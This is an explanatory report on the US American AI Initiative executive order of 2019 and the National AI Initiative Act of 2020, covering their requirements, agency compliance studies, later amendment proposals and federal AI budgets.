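# The American AI Initiative (2019) and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020

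## What the 2019 order and the 2020 act required

President Donald Trump launched the American AI Initiative, the federal strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), on 11 February 2019 by signing Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Almost two years later Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The act created the National AI Initiative, which runs until 1 January 2031, and gave it a White House office, a committee of agency officials, a committee of outside advisers and a temporary task force. The order and the act both concern the federal government's own work on AI: research money, data, computing power, technical standards and training. Neither regulates the companies that build AI systems.

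### Orders, statutes and money

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. Its authority comes from the Constitution and from laws passed by Congress. A president cannot use an order to override a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided, and any later president can revoke the order. A statute needs a majority vote in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then either the president's signature or, after a veto, a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Only another statute can repeal it, so a policy written into a statute remains law when a new president takes office, though officials still have to carry it out.

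Funding a programme that Congress has authorised usually takes a second law. An authorisation permits spending on a purpose, often up to a stated sum, while an appropriation provides the money that can be spent. The two amounts can differ widely, as they did recently for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, for which Congress had appropriated up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026. The bill's sponsor called the $20 million "insufficient", proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal.

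Both texts repeatedly mention two White House offices. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates research across agencies, but it does not control their budgets. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has much more influence over agencies because it prepares the president's annual budget request and issues guidance that agencies must follow. Senior agency officials meet in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the White House created in 2018 under the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy.

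### What Trump ordered in 2019

The Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the official text of the order. Trump set six objectives in it:

- sustained investment in AI research and development
- better access to federal data, models and computing resources
- fewer barriers to the use of AI
- technical standards that limit vulnerability to attack and support public trust
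- training for researchers, users and workers
- an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI against strategic competitors and foreign adversaries

The Select Committee was to coordinate the work. Its co-chairs decided which agencies had to take part, from those that carry out basic AI research, develop or deploy AI, give educational grants, or regulate how AI is used.

The order set deadlines for its main instructions. By 12 May 2019, 90 days after the signing, OMB had to publish a notice asking the public which federal data and models needed better access or quality. It also had to investigate, with the Select Committee, the obstacles researchers faced. The Select Committee's recommendations on education and the workforce were due the same day. OMB's revised guidance on how agencies catalogue their data and source code was due on 11 June, 120 days after the signing, as was the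 action plan on protecting American technology.

The largest set of tasks was due on 10 August, the 180-day deadline. By then the Select Committee had to send the president a report on cloud computing for federally funded AI research, and agencies had to consider how to improve the data that researchers had asked for. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, had to produce a plan for the government's part in developing technical standards. OMB had to send every agency a memorandum on regulation.

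That memorandum was the part of the order most directly relevant to the private sector. It was to guide agencies in deciding whether and how to regulate AI in their fields, and to cover ways of reducing barriers to its use while protecting civil liberties, privacy and national security. OMB had to publish a draft for comment before issuing the final version. Each implementing agency with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to review its authority over AI and send OMB an Agency AI Plan for acting consistently with the memorandum. OMB finished the memorandum more than a year late, which delayed the plans as well.

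The order was much less strict about funding. Heads of research agencies had to "consider" AI a priority and budget an "appropriate" amount for it, but the order set no figure or minimum. It was firmer about reporting. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations each year, agency heads had to identify the programmes to which the priority applied and estimate the spending on each, using the existing channel for coordinating computing research across agencies. Six agencies (the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services, together with NASA and the National Science Foundation) also had to favour AI when allocating time on high-performance computers, "to the extent appropriate". Trump made the whole order subject to the availability of appropriations, so it could direct money that Congress had voted but could not add to it.

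The action plan, the order's sixth objective, was based on a separate National Security Presidential Memorandum, a type of directive that presidents use for security policy. Trump issued the memorandum on the day he signed the order, and its subject was protecting the American advantage in AI and related critical technologies. The president's national security adviser was to organise the plan, and the agencies that had received the memorandum were to carry it out once the president approved it. The plan could be classified in full or in part. Outsiders can check whether NIST published a standards plan, but they have no comparable way to check the sixth objective.

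The order defines AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research on core techniques, prototypes, applications, supporting systems, data sets and standards. This is circular, since a reader has to know what AI is before counting the investments in it. The definition makes some sense as a budget category, because officials can use it to decide what to add up. It works badly in the passages on regulation, where agencies had to review their authority over "applications of AI", which would literally mean applications of federal investments.

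### How the act became law

Congress began work on a statute within months of the order. In May 2019 Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. In March 2020 Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican of the House Science Committee, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in the House, and the final law kept that bill's name. Neither bill passed on its own. Congress instead added the measure, as Division E, to the annual defence authorisation bill, which attracts legislation with little connection to defence because it passes every year.

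The defence bill wrote into law much of the policy that Trump had started by order, but he vetoed it on 23 December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. He wanted Congress to repeal Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and he opposed renaming military bases that honoured Confederate officers and limiting troop withdrawals from abroad. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 on 28 December, and the Senate by 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021. The act's deadlines therefore run from 1 January 2021, despite the year in its title.

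The override votes are poor evidence of support for the AI provisions, because members were voting on the entire defence bill. The agreement among congressional committees is a better indication. *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation should become law* (2020), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, reports that nearly 20 committees, from both parties, had to agree on the 63 pages of Division E. It describes the result as "the closest thing to a national strategy on AI" that Congress had formally endorsed. Supporters argued that AI would affect every sector of the economy, that the country needed urgent research to stay ahead, and that a civilian-led programme could coordinate and speed up federal investment in trustworthy systems.

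The act told officials to write a strategic plan within two years, and it created the bodies that would write the plan, comment on it and report on it. Congress did not rank research problems in the act or set targets for them. The CNAS description of the act as a "strategy" therefore suits this planning process better than the substance of the act as passed.

### The machinery of the act

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) codifies the act and lists its four purposes, which are to lead in AI research, to lead in developing and using trustworthy AI, to prepare the workforce for AI, and to coordinate AI research among the civilian agencies, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Four bodies carry out the work. The act requires an "Interagency Committee" without naming one, and the existing Select Committee took on that role.

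| Body | Who appoints it | Main duties | Deadlines as enacted | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative Office | The OSTP director sets it up and appoints its head | Support both committees; act as the contact point on federal AI activities; conduct public outreach; spread results across agencies | Annual estimate of its funding needs, which the OSTP director sends with the president's budget | None of its own |
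| Select Committee, as the Interagency Committee | The OSTP director, who co-chairs it with Commerce, the National Science Foundation or Energy in yearly rotation | Coordinate agency programmes; write a strategic plan; propose a joint budget to OMB | Plan by 1 January 2023, with updates at least every three years; budget report to Congress within 90 days of each president's budget | None of its own |
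| Advisory Committee | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other senior officials | Advise the president and the Initiative Office; run a subcommittee on law enforcement | First report by 1 January 2022, then at least every three years | None of its own; exempt from the usual expiry rule for advisory committees |
| Task Force | The directors of OSTP and the National Science Foundation, as co-chairs, choose 12 members | Study whether to create a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and draw up a roadmap for it | Members by 1 May 2021; interim report within 12 months of the last appointment; final report six months later | 90 days after the final report |

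Under the act, the Select Committee sets goals and metrics in the strategic plan. The Advisory Committee reviews progress against those metrics and judges whether the plan is helping to keep the United States in the lead, and the Select Committee must consider its recommendations. Congress also gave the Advisory Committee 13 topics to cover, including job losses, legal accountability, and progress toward artificial general intelligence. The yearly budget report goes to 15 congressional committees.

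These duties were hard to enforce, so much depended on how far each administration wanted to carry them out. Congress set no penalty for a late plan or a missing report. It required "sufficient staff" for the Initiative Office without specifying a number, and it let the Select Committee propose a joint budget but left OMB free to ignore it.

The Task Force had the narrowest job, which was to make recommendations for the NAIRR, a shared system that would give researchers and students computing power, data sets prepared for AI work, and support in using them. Congress did not create the NAIRR itself, but it required the Task Force to recommend an agency to run it, rules for governing it, security and privacy requirements, and a way to pay for it. Four of the 12 members came from the Select Committee, four from universities and four from private organisations.

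The act also gave particular agencies work. The National Science Foundation was to fund a network of AI research institutes through five-year awards, again "subject to the availability of funds". NIST was to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems, and NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, was to open an AI centre, for which Congress authorised $10 million in 2021. AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists a required National Academies study of AI's effects on the American workforce, with a report due within two years.

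The act's definition of AI has been used more widely than the rest of the act. It defines AI as a "machine-based system" that pursues objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to produce options for information or action. The wording closely follows the definition adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. President Joe Biden used the act's definition, by cross-reference, in his executive order on AI of October 2023. Trump used it again in the January 2025 order that set out his own policy after he revoked Biden's order.

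Neither the 2019 order nor the 2020 act places duties on private developers. According to AGORA, the act applies mainly to government. Neither text requires companies to obtain a licence or pass a test, and neither imposes fines on them. The two texts also give no new legal remedy to people harmed by AI systems. By its own terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The act addresses bias and civil rights through research, outreach and advice, but creates no new grounds for a lawsuit.

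### Legal status in 2026

Biden left the 2019 order in place, and the AI order that Trump revoked in January 2025 was Biden's. Most of the 2019 order's instructions were one-time tasks whose deadlines passed long ago, so what remains is mainly the research priority and the yearly spending reports. More of the act still applies. Its Task Force has ended, as Congress intended, but the duties to coordinate, plan and report continue until the Initiative expires in 2031. The expiry clause ends "the Initiative" but does not repeal the whole statute. On that wording, the act's definition of AI would survive, which matters for later texts that borrow it.

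Several proposals of 2026 would amend the act. The broadest came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), they published a discussion draft on 4 June to gather comments before introducing a bill. The draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into the act and add a programme of prize competitions. The OSTP director, working through the Select Committee, would list priorities for public data and choose 20 datasets to prioritise. The draft would also establish the NAIRR in law, with a steering group inside the Select Committee and a non-governmental operator.

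These additions would not change the Initiative's 2031 end date. The prize programmes would last five years from enactment and so outlive the Initiative, even though OSTP would run them through the committee that exists to coordinate it. The draft would also use two definitions of AI. It keeps the act's definition for the act itself, but its new rules on advanced models use a list of four kinds of system and technique, close to one that Congress wrote into the defence law for fiscal year 2019.

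Most of the dispute over the draft was about other matters. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reported that a trade group for technology companies welcomed the NAIRR provisions, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, attacked the three-year block on state AI laws. The House Democrats' commission on AI declined to support the draft. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported a common view that the draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

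Parts of it advanced separately. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to put the standards centre into law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9363 (119th)* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the bill as an amendment to the 2020 act. Roll Call reported that the committee also voted 29–0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR. The same committee had approved an earlier CREATE AI Act in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but that bill never became law. The prize competitions reappeared on 29 June in another amendment to the 2020 act, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 9506 (119th)* (2026) shows was sent to the same committee.

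The draft's rules for developers went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from companies building the most advanced models, with requirements that vary by developer size.

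## Whether agencies carried out the order: what the compliance checks found

Federal agencies carried out some of the 2019 order's instructions, several of them late. For more than half of the instructions, outside researchers could not tell whether anyone had acted. The evidence comes from OSTP's reporting on its own programme, from researchers at Stanford University, and from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

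### The White House's account of the first year

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative: Year One Annual Report* (2020) opens with a letter from Michael Kratsios, then the U.S. chief technology officer, and his deputy, Lynne Parker, saying that the administration had made "critical progress" in carrying out the strategy. Most of their evidence consisted of published documents: an updated strategic plan for AI research, the first government-wide figures for spending on non-defence AI research, draft principles for regulating AI, and a NIST plan for technical standards.

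The NIST plan is the best example of the order working as Trump intended. NIST published it on 9 August 2019, one day before the deadline. OMB later told agencies to use the plan to direct their own work on standards.

Other entries on the list are weaker evidence of compliance. OSTP's timeline of actions to advance the American AI Initiative includes a White House summit from May 2018 and a budget memorandum from July 2018, both of which predate the order. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the programme that coordinates computing research across agencies, also mostly covers work from before the order. Kratsios and Parker wrote that the administration had "released" the first federal document on regulating AI, but this was a draft, and OMB published it five months after the order's deadline for the final version.

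OSTP arranged its report under six headings that do not match the order's six objectives. International engagement and the government's own use of AI have their own chapters, technical standards are covered in the chapter on removing barriers, and the action plan to protect American technology has no chapter. The report is therefore poorly suited to checking whether agencies carried out each of the order's instructions.

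### How many requirements agencies met

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho made that kind of check in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy*, a December 2022 white paper for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Their 2023 conference paper, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, explained the method and repeated the main results.

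The researchers went through three legal texts line by line and listed every instruction to act, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider". The texts were the 2019 order; Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, on the government's own use of AI; and the AI in Government Act of 2020, which was meant to help agencies adopt AI. The researchers left out the National AI Initiative Act because Congress had assigned the Advisory Committee to track its progress. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence on each of the 45 requirements they had listed, and classed each one as implemented, not implemented or unknown. Where an instruction was vague, they resolved the doubt in the agencies' favour.

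The published totals do not agree. The white paper's summary puts the share of requirements implemented at less than 40%. The text of the conference paper lists 11 requirements as implemented, 7 as not implemented and 26 as unknown, a total of 44. A table of percentages in the same paper resolves the discrepancy, although its "implemented" and "not implemented" headings are swapped. As printed, the table shows agencies meeting 67% of the AI in Government Act's requirements, while the text says they missed all four of the act's deadlines. With the headings corrected, the percentages convert to whole numbers that total 45 requirements, 12 of them implemented.

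| Legal text | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out about 27% of all the requirements and 39% of those in the 2019 order. The summary's "less than 40%" may have come from the figure for the order alone.

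Compliance with the order was better than with the other two texts, and the researchers found only one of its requirements clearly unmet. The 13 requirements whose status is unknown are harder to interpret, and include instructions to make data and source code more accessible to AI researchers and to make better use of education and training programmes. Officials could have done some of this in internal meetings and memoranda that left no public record, so the nine confirmed items are best read as a minimum.

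The compliance checks do not show that agencies acted on time. OMB published its notice asking which federal data needed better access on 10 July 2019, about two months late. The Select Committee's report on cloud computing was about 16 months late, according to Lawrence and colleagues, and OMB's memorandum on regulation was nearly as late. The single success under the AI in Government Act was an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. It owed little to the act, since OSTP had already listed the centre as an achievement in February 2020, ten months before Congress required it.

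### From OMB's memorandum to the agency plans

Section 6 of the order, on regulation, is the easiest part to trace from the president to the agencies. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue a memorandum by 10 August 2019. OMB did not request comments on a draft until January 2020, and it accepted them until 13 March (Office of Management and Budget, 2020). Its director, Russell Vought, signed the final version, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the election.

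In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020) told agencies how to treat AI developed and used outside the federal government. They were to avoid rules that would hold AI to "an impossibly high standard", and to consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. They were also to compare the risks of using an AI system with the risks of doing without it. If the system reduced the overall risk, the rules should presumably permit it.

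The memorandum set out ten principles for these decisions, including public participation, weighing costs against benefits, non-discrimination, transparency, and safety and security. It also listed alternatives to regulation, such as guidance, voluntary standards, and pilot programmes in which an agency waives some of its rules. In some circumstances, agencies could use their powers against inconsistent state laws that prevented a national market from forming.

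Vought took his definition of AI from the defence law for fiscal year 2019 instead of using the order's circular one, and he limited the memorandum's focus to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialised tasks. Today's general-purpose models fit this description badly. One concern in an appendix does apply to them: a system pursuing its defined goals may depart from what people originally intended and cause harm.

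Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the memorandum's scope reasonable and its understanding of AI nuanced, but cited "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation.

The next step belonged to the agencies. Vought gave them until 17 May 2021 to send OMB their Agency AI Plans and required them to post the plans on their websites. A template asked for five things:

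- laws that authorised the agency to regulate AI specifically
- information about private-sector AI that the agency was already collecting
- the most important uses of AI within its regulatory powers
- existing rules or procedures that held back AI
- regulatory actions that it was planning or considering

The order and the memorandum left the co-chairs of the Select Committee to choose which agencies had to answer. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the committee for the list and received no answer. They made their own list of 41, consisting of the cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulatory agencies and the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID). For each one, they looked at the web address OMB had prescribed, ran a general web search, searched the agency's site and checked the government's AI publications library.

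By November 2022, 18 months after the deadline, the researchers had found plans from five of the 41 agencies, or 12%: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and USAID. That percentage depends on the researchers' guess about which agencies had to comply. If the co-chairs had chosen only 20, the same five plans would make 25%. Some agencies that had posted no plan would be hard to leave off any plausible list. The Department of Transportation, for example, oversees both civil aviation and vehicle safety standards.

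The five published plans also varied greatly in quality. The Department of Energy (2021) wrote "None" under all five headings. In a web notice of 15 August 2021, *M-21-06* (2021), the department also said it had "no information in response" to the memorandum. Health and Human Services identified 11 laws that gave it direct or indirect authority over AI, more than 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 barriers and four planned regulatory actions.

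Part of this contrast may come from how the two departments read the template. It called for laws authorising rules "specifically" on AI, and few laws of the time mentioned AI at all, so "None" could be correct. Health and Human Services also included laws that applied indirectly, as a law covering products that happen to contain AI would. It was also better prepared. It had been working on an AI strategy, and its Food and Drug Administration had an action plan for medical devices that use AI. A literal reading of the template does not explain why the Energy Department also listed no uses, barriers or plans. The count treats both departments as having complied because it measures whether they published a plan, not whether the plan was useful.

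### Was there a leadership vacuum?

Stanford HAI concluded that the extent of non-implementation "suggests a leadership vacuum and capacity gap" in the agencies and nationally. Capacity means staff, money and technical expertise. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs entered government in 2020, while 60% went into industry.

The count alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because the status of more than half of the 45 requirements is unknown, and a missing public record does not prove that officials did nothing. This objection is weaker for the Agency AI Plans. The memorandum required agencies to post them publicly, so an agency that sent its plan only to OMB did not fully comply.

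Another weakness is that the study weights all requirements equally, so an instruction to "consider" AI a research priority counts as much as the memorandum on regulation. Lawrence and colleagues accept this criticism and published their line-by-line results so that readers could apply their own weights, but they argue that agencies also missed many of the important items. The results cannot show that AI policy was managed worse than the rest of the government's work, because agencies miss deadlines on many subjects and the researchers knew of few similar studies outside AI for comparison.

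Another possible explanation for the missing plans is the change of president. A law firm's note, *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, pointed out in 2020 that OMB's timing pushed the agencies' planning into a new administration. By May 2021 Biden's appointees were running the departments, and their first major task on AI regulation was to show consistency with guidance from Trump's last weeks in office. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that agencies may put less effort into a policy they do not expect to last. However, Biden never revoked the order, so the agencies were still formally required to produce the plans.

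Ho sat on the Advisory Committee, so he was assessing a system he was part of. This gave him inside knowledge, and perhaps a reason to favour stronger central leadership. Others can use the published data to check whether his role affected the coding.

The best evidence on leadership comes from a separate requirement, in Executive Order 13960, that agencies publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. Researchers could check the inventories against an earlier survey of which agencies used AI, but they had no such check for the plans. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies with known uses, 23 had published no inventory. Some published inventories had obvious omissions. For example, Customs and Border Protection did not list its facial recognition system for travellers, although it had a public website about the system.

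After the white paper appeared, at least eight agencies, including the Departments of Transportation and the Treasury, posted an inventory or an explanation. They did so within about eight months, so a lack of technical staff is unlikely to have been the main obstacle to publishing. OMB has extra authority over the finances of nearly all the agencies that posted an inventory, and Lawrence and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure from the White House matters. This pattern supports the claim about leadership better than the claim about capacity. For the Agency AI Plans, the central failure was that officials did not tell the public which agencies owed a plan, and 18 months after the deadline most of the likely ones had not posted any.

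A later Stanford HAI study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), partly addresses the complaint about relying on public evidence because it also draws on anonymous interviews with chief AI officers, the officials in charge of AI at each agency. According to the conclusions FedScoop quoted, agencies were naming these officers unevenly, publishing few of their compliance plans and requesting too little money for AI. These duties came after the 2019 order, so the study cannot fill in the 13 unknowns, but it does suggest that the problems of 2022 were not due only to one change of administration. Ho was again an author and was still on the Advisory Committee.

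### The Government Accountability Office

GAO auditors reported similar findings in December 2023. They counted about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in agency inventories but found some of the data incomplete or wrong. Agencies had begun to meet their legal duties on AI but had much left to do. OMB, for instance, had not yet issued the guidance on buying and using AI that the AI in Government Act required. Other agencies could not write the plans that depended on it, which repeated the problem with M-21-06.

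GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agreed, three agreed in part, four took no position, and two each rejected one recommendation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that by July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations between them, and the other 16 had carried out none. The Department of Transportation carried out one of the four by submitting plans to OMB for achieving consistency with OMB's guidance. This description fits the Agency AI Plan that the department had not posted in 2022, but agencies also owed OMB similar plans under the AI in Government Act, and GAO does not say in its summary which guidance it means.

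A low completion rate does not necessarily mean low legal compliance, because an agency may disagree with an auditor's recommendation or fix the problem another way. The figures still weaken the excuse that agencies were merely slow to learn of their duties, since the auditors had told each of them what was missing 19 months earlier.

The main purpose of the 2025 report was to list the duties then in force. GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda, including the 2019 order, the 2020 act and M-21-06. As of July 2025, it found 94 requirements that applied across the government, or affected all of it, and still called for work. It also identified ten groups that help oversee or advise on federal AI, including the Initiative Office and the Advisory Committee.

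GAO did not test whether agencies were meeting the 94 requirements. It listed OSTP's duty to establish the Initiative Office, for example, but did not assess how well OSTP had done so. The count of 94 is also a poor measure of progress since 2022, because Lawrence and colleagues included one-time tasks whose deadlines had passed, while GAO included only current duties and drew on more laws and orders. GAO's staff interviewed officials at the Commerce Department and the General Services Administration. Officials at OMB and OSTP, the two White House offices with the most responsibility for the 2019 order, declined to meet with them, though OSTP sent written comments on the findings.

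## How coordination inside government worked: the Initiative Office, the plans and the budgets

GAO did not assess how well the coordinating bodies worked, but budget reports, staff lists and strategic plans provide some evidence. Officials counted AI spending every year through three administrations, while OMB and Congress continued to make the funding decisions. The Initiative Office rarely appears in public documents after 2024.

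### How agencies' figures become a budget

NITRD, the programme that coordinates computing research, created a budget category for AI in response to the 2019 order. It has published a combined figure for AI research spending every year since the fiscal 2020 request. "Core" spending covers projects mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision. "Crosscut" spending covers the AI share of projects with another main purpose, such as robotics or the analysis of large data sets. The first totals left out defence research. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022), a market analysis for government contractors, described the Defense Department's figures as new.

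Agency officials discuss their programmes in NITRD's AI working group, which GAO says covers 32 agencies. A separate subcommittee on machine learning does much of the Select Committee's practical work. The Select Committee's joint budget proposal goes to OMB, which decides what goes into the president's request, and Congress decides what to fund.

| Body | Part in the budget cycle | What it can make an agency do |
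|---|---|---|
| NITRD | Collects spending figures and runs working groups | Nothing itself, though the order and the act require the reporting |
| Initiative Office | Supports the committees and answers outside enquiries | Nothing |
| Select Committee | Writes the plan and proposes a joint budget | Nothing; it can only ask |
| OMB | Prepares the president's request and issues guidance | Change its budget request and follow the guidance |
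| Congress | Passes laws and appropriates money | Carry out a programme, or stop one |

Under the U.S. Code, an agency joins the Select Committee by agreement between its head and the OSTP director. The act bars the Initiative from directing intelligence activities, although one of the Initiative's purposes is to coordinate AI research with the intelligence agencies.

The published budget reports add up the agencies' requests after the president's budget has gone to Congress. They contain no separate proposal from the Select Committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee ever persuaded OMB to move money between agencies.

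OSTP has more influence when it acts with OMB. Each year, the directors of the two offices send agency heads a memorandum on research priorities. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that Russell Vought, who had returned as OMB director, and Michael Kratsios, who had become OSTP director, put AI and quantum computing first for fiscal 2027. A White House page, *Science: A New Golden Age*, lists another memorandum for fiscal 2028. This practice predates the order and does not depend on the Select Committee or the Initiative Office.

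### The Initiative Office

OSTP launched the Initiative Office in January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term. Its first director, Lynne Parker, was also deputy U.S. chief technology officer. She was on loan from the University of Tennessee, according to *Lynne Parker*, her biography on the OECD's AI site. She left in 2022. Wade Shen was director by October 2023 and Karen Kornbluh by November 2024, so the office had at least three directors in under four years.

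The office was small. OSTP's staff list of October 2023 has more than 130 names, but only Shen and his deputy, Mark Latonero, have job titles that mention the Initiative Office. The office probably had more staff, because people seconded to it may have had other titles. Shen was also a senior adviser to OSTP's director. A year later the office had at least three officials: Kornbluh, Diane Staheli and Travis Hoppe. Staheli and Hoppe were among the co-chairs of the machine-learning subcommittee.

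Congress expected the office to borrow staff from other agencies. Borrowing brings in specialists without a large permanent payroll, but they leave when their assignments end. The arrangement also makes the office dependent on the agencies it is supposed to coordinate.

Less is documented about the office in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 GAO described it as having a director and seconded staff, but named nobody. The main evidence of a change comes from two budget reports by the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the Select Committee's parent body. NSTC's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) includes the office's initials in its title and lists Kornbluh on its roster. The next edition, NSTC's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), covers the fiscal 2026 request and does not mention the office.

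The post may not be vacant, because the act lets OSTP's director "designate" an existing team as the Initiative Office, and such a team could work without publicity. But the office's legal duties include public outreach and acting as the contact point for companies, universities and nonprofits, and it can hardly do either if outsiders cannot find out who runs it. Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024) reported that Trump had chosen Parker to return to the White House in a different job, running his council of science advisers and serving as counselor to OSTP's director.

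### The plan, the report and the estimate

The strategic plan for AI research is older than the order and the act. The Obama administration published the first edition in 2016, with seven strategies. The 2019 edition added an eighth, on partnerships with the private sector. The Center for Data Innovation welcomed this addition in *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI* (2019) as a way to widen access to data, facilities and expertise. The 2023 edition added a ninth, on international collaboration.

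The Select Committee published the 2023 edition in May 2023, about five months after the act's deadline. Because the act allows at most three years between updates, the next one was due by May 2026. Work on it had started by 29 April 2025, when NITRD gave the public a month to suggest how to rewrite the "previous administration's" plan. NITRD posted the replies as *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that OSTP lead the update. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Action Plan's research priorities included making AI systems easier to interpret, control and protect from failure.

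No successor appears to have come out by early December 2026. If that is right, the Select Committee has missed the act's deadline. NSTC's 2026 supplement cites the Action Plan as the source of its AI priorities and does not mention a strategic plan for AI. Congress also wanted metrics for judging agencies' work. NSTC describes the 2026 request as "performance-driven", but the only measurements in the supplement are dollar amounts.

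The act also requires a budget report to Congress within 90 days of each president's budget. The 2024 supplement, which serves as the report for fiscal 2025, came out in November 2024, about eight months after the budget. The fiscal 2026 report was even later. The budget went to Congress on 2 May 2025, so the report was due at the end of July, but NSTC published it in May 2026. By then the fiscal year was more than half over, and it was too late for the report to help Congress decide that year's spending.

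The later report was also less detailed. NSTC's 2024 report described the working groups' activities and listed each agency's funding for the AI Research Institutes, the university-based centres that the act wrote into law. The 2026 report left out both and gave a web link for the institutes, although the act requires a description of them.

The third output is OSTP's yearly estimate of the funding the Initiative Office needs, with a summary of each agency's contribution. Neither public supplement shows what the office cost or which agencies paid for it, though OSTP may have sent the estimate to Congress separately.

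### Money authorised and money reported

For fiscal years 2021 to 2025, the act authorised $4,796.25 million for AI work at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and $1,150.14 million for an AI research programme at the Energy Department. No line in the appropriations laws matches either sum, because Congress funds most research at both agencies through much broader accounts. The closest comparison is the agencies' reported AI spending, which NSTC published for fiscal years 2023 to 2025.

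| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, authorised | 957.0 | 1,004.8 | 1,055.1 |
| NSF, reported AI research | 797.5 | 824.9 | 890.1 |
| Energy, authorised | 229.0 | 245.0 | 262.2 |
| Energy, reported AI research | 181.6 | 407.5 | 560.2 |

NSF reported about 83% of the authorised amount over the three years, a shortfall of roughly $500 million. The Energy Department reported less than the authorised amount in 2023 and about twice as much in 2025. Its figures leave out the nuclear weapons agency but include AI work in offices for nuclear power, fossil fuels and energy efficiency, so they do not prove that Congress funded the particular programme it had authorised.

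For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research across all agencies, a third less than the $4.2 billion estimated for 2025. NSTC explained that agencies usually spend more than they request in high-priority fields, and that they were looking for savings. Comparing only requests, to allow for that extra spending, still shows a 15% fall from the $3.3 billion requested for 2025. NSF's part fell by a quarter. The request for AI fell by less than the request for computing research as a whole, which fell by 30%. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026) reported that House Democrats brought up the budget and staff turnover with Kratsios at a hearing that January.

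In February 2020, the White House pledged to double non-defence AI research within two years. The first request under the new accounting, for fiscal 2020, was about $970 million, so doubling it meant about $1.9 billion for 2022. GovWin put the 2023 request at $1.8 billion, nearly 6% above the previous year's, which implies about $1.7 billion for 2022. On that measure the pledge fell short, though Biden was president by the time the 2022 request went to Congress. Agencies outside the Defense Department did report spending about $2.5 billion for 2023, more than double the 2020 request, but that was a year late and the figure may rest on a wider count.

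### What the totals cannot show

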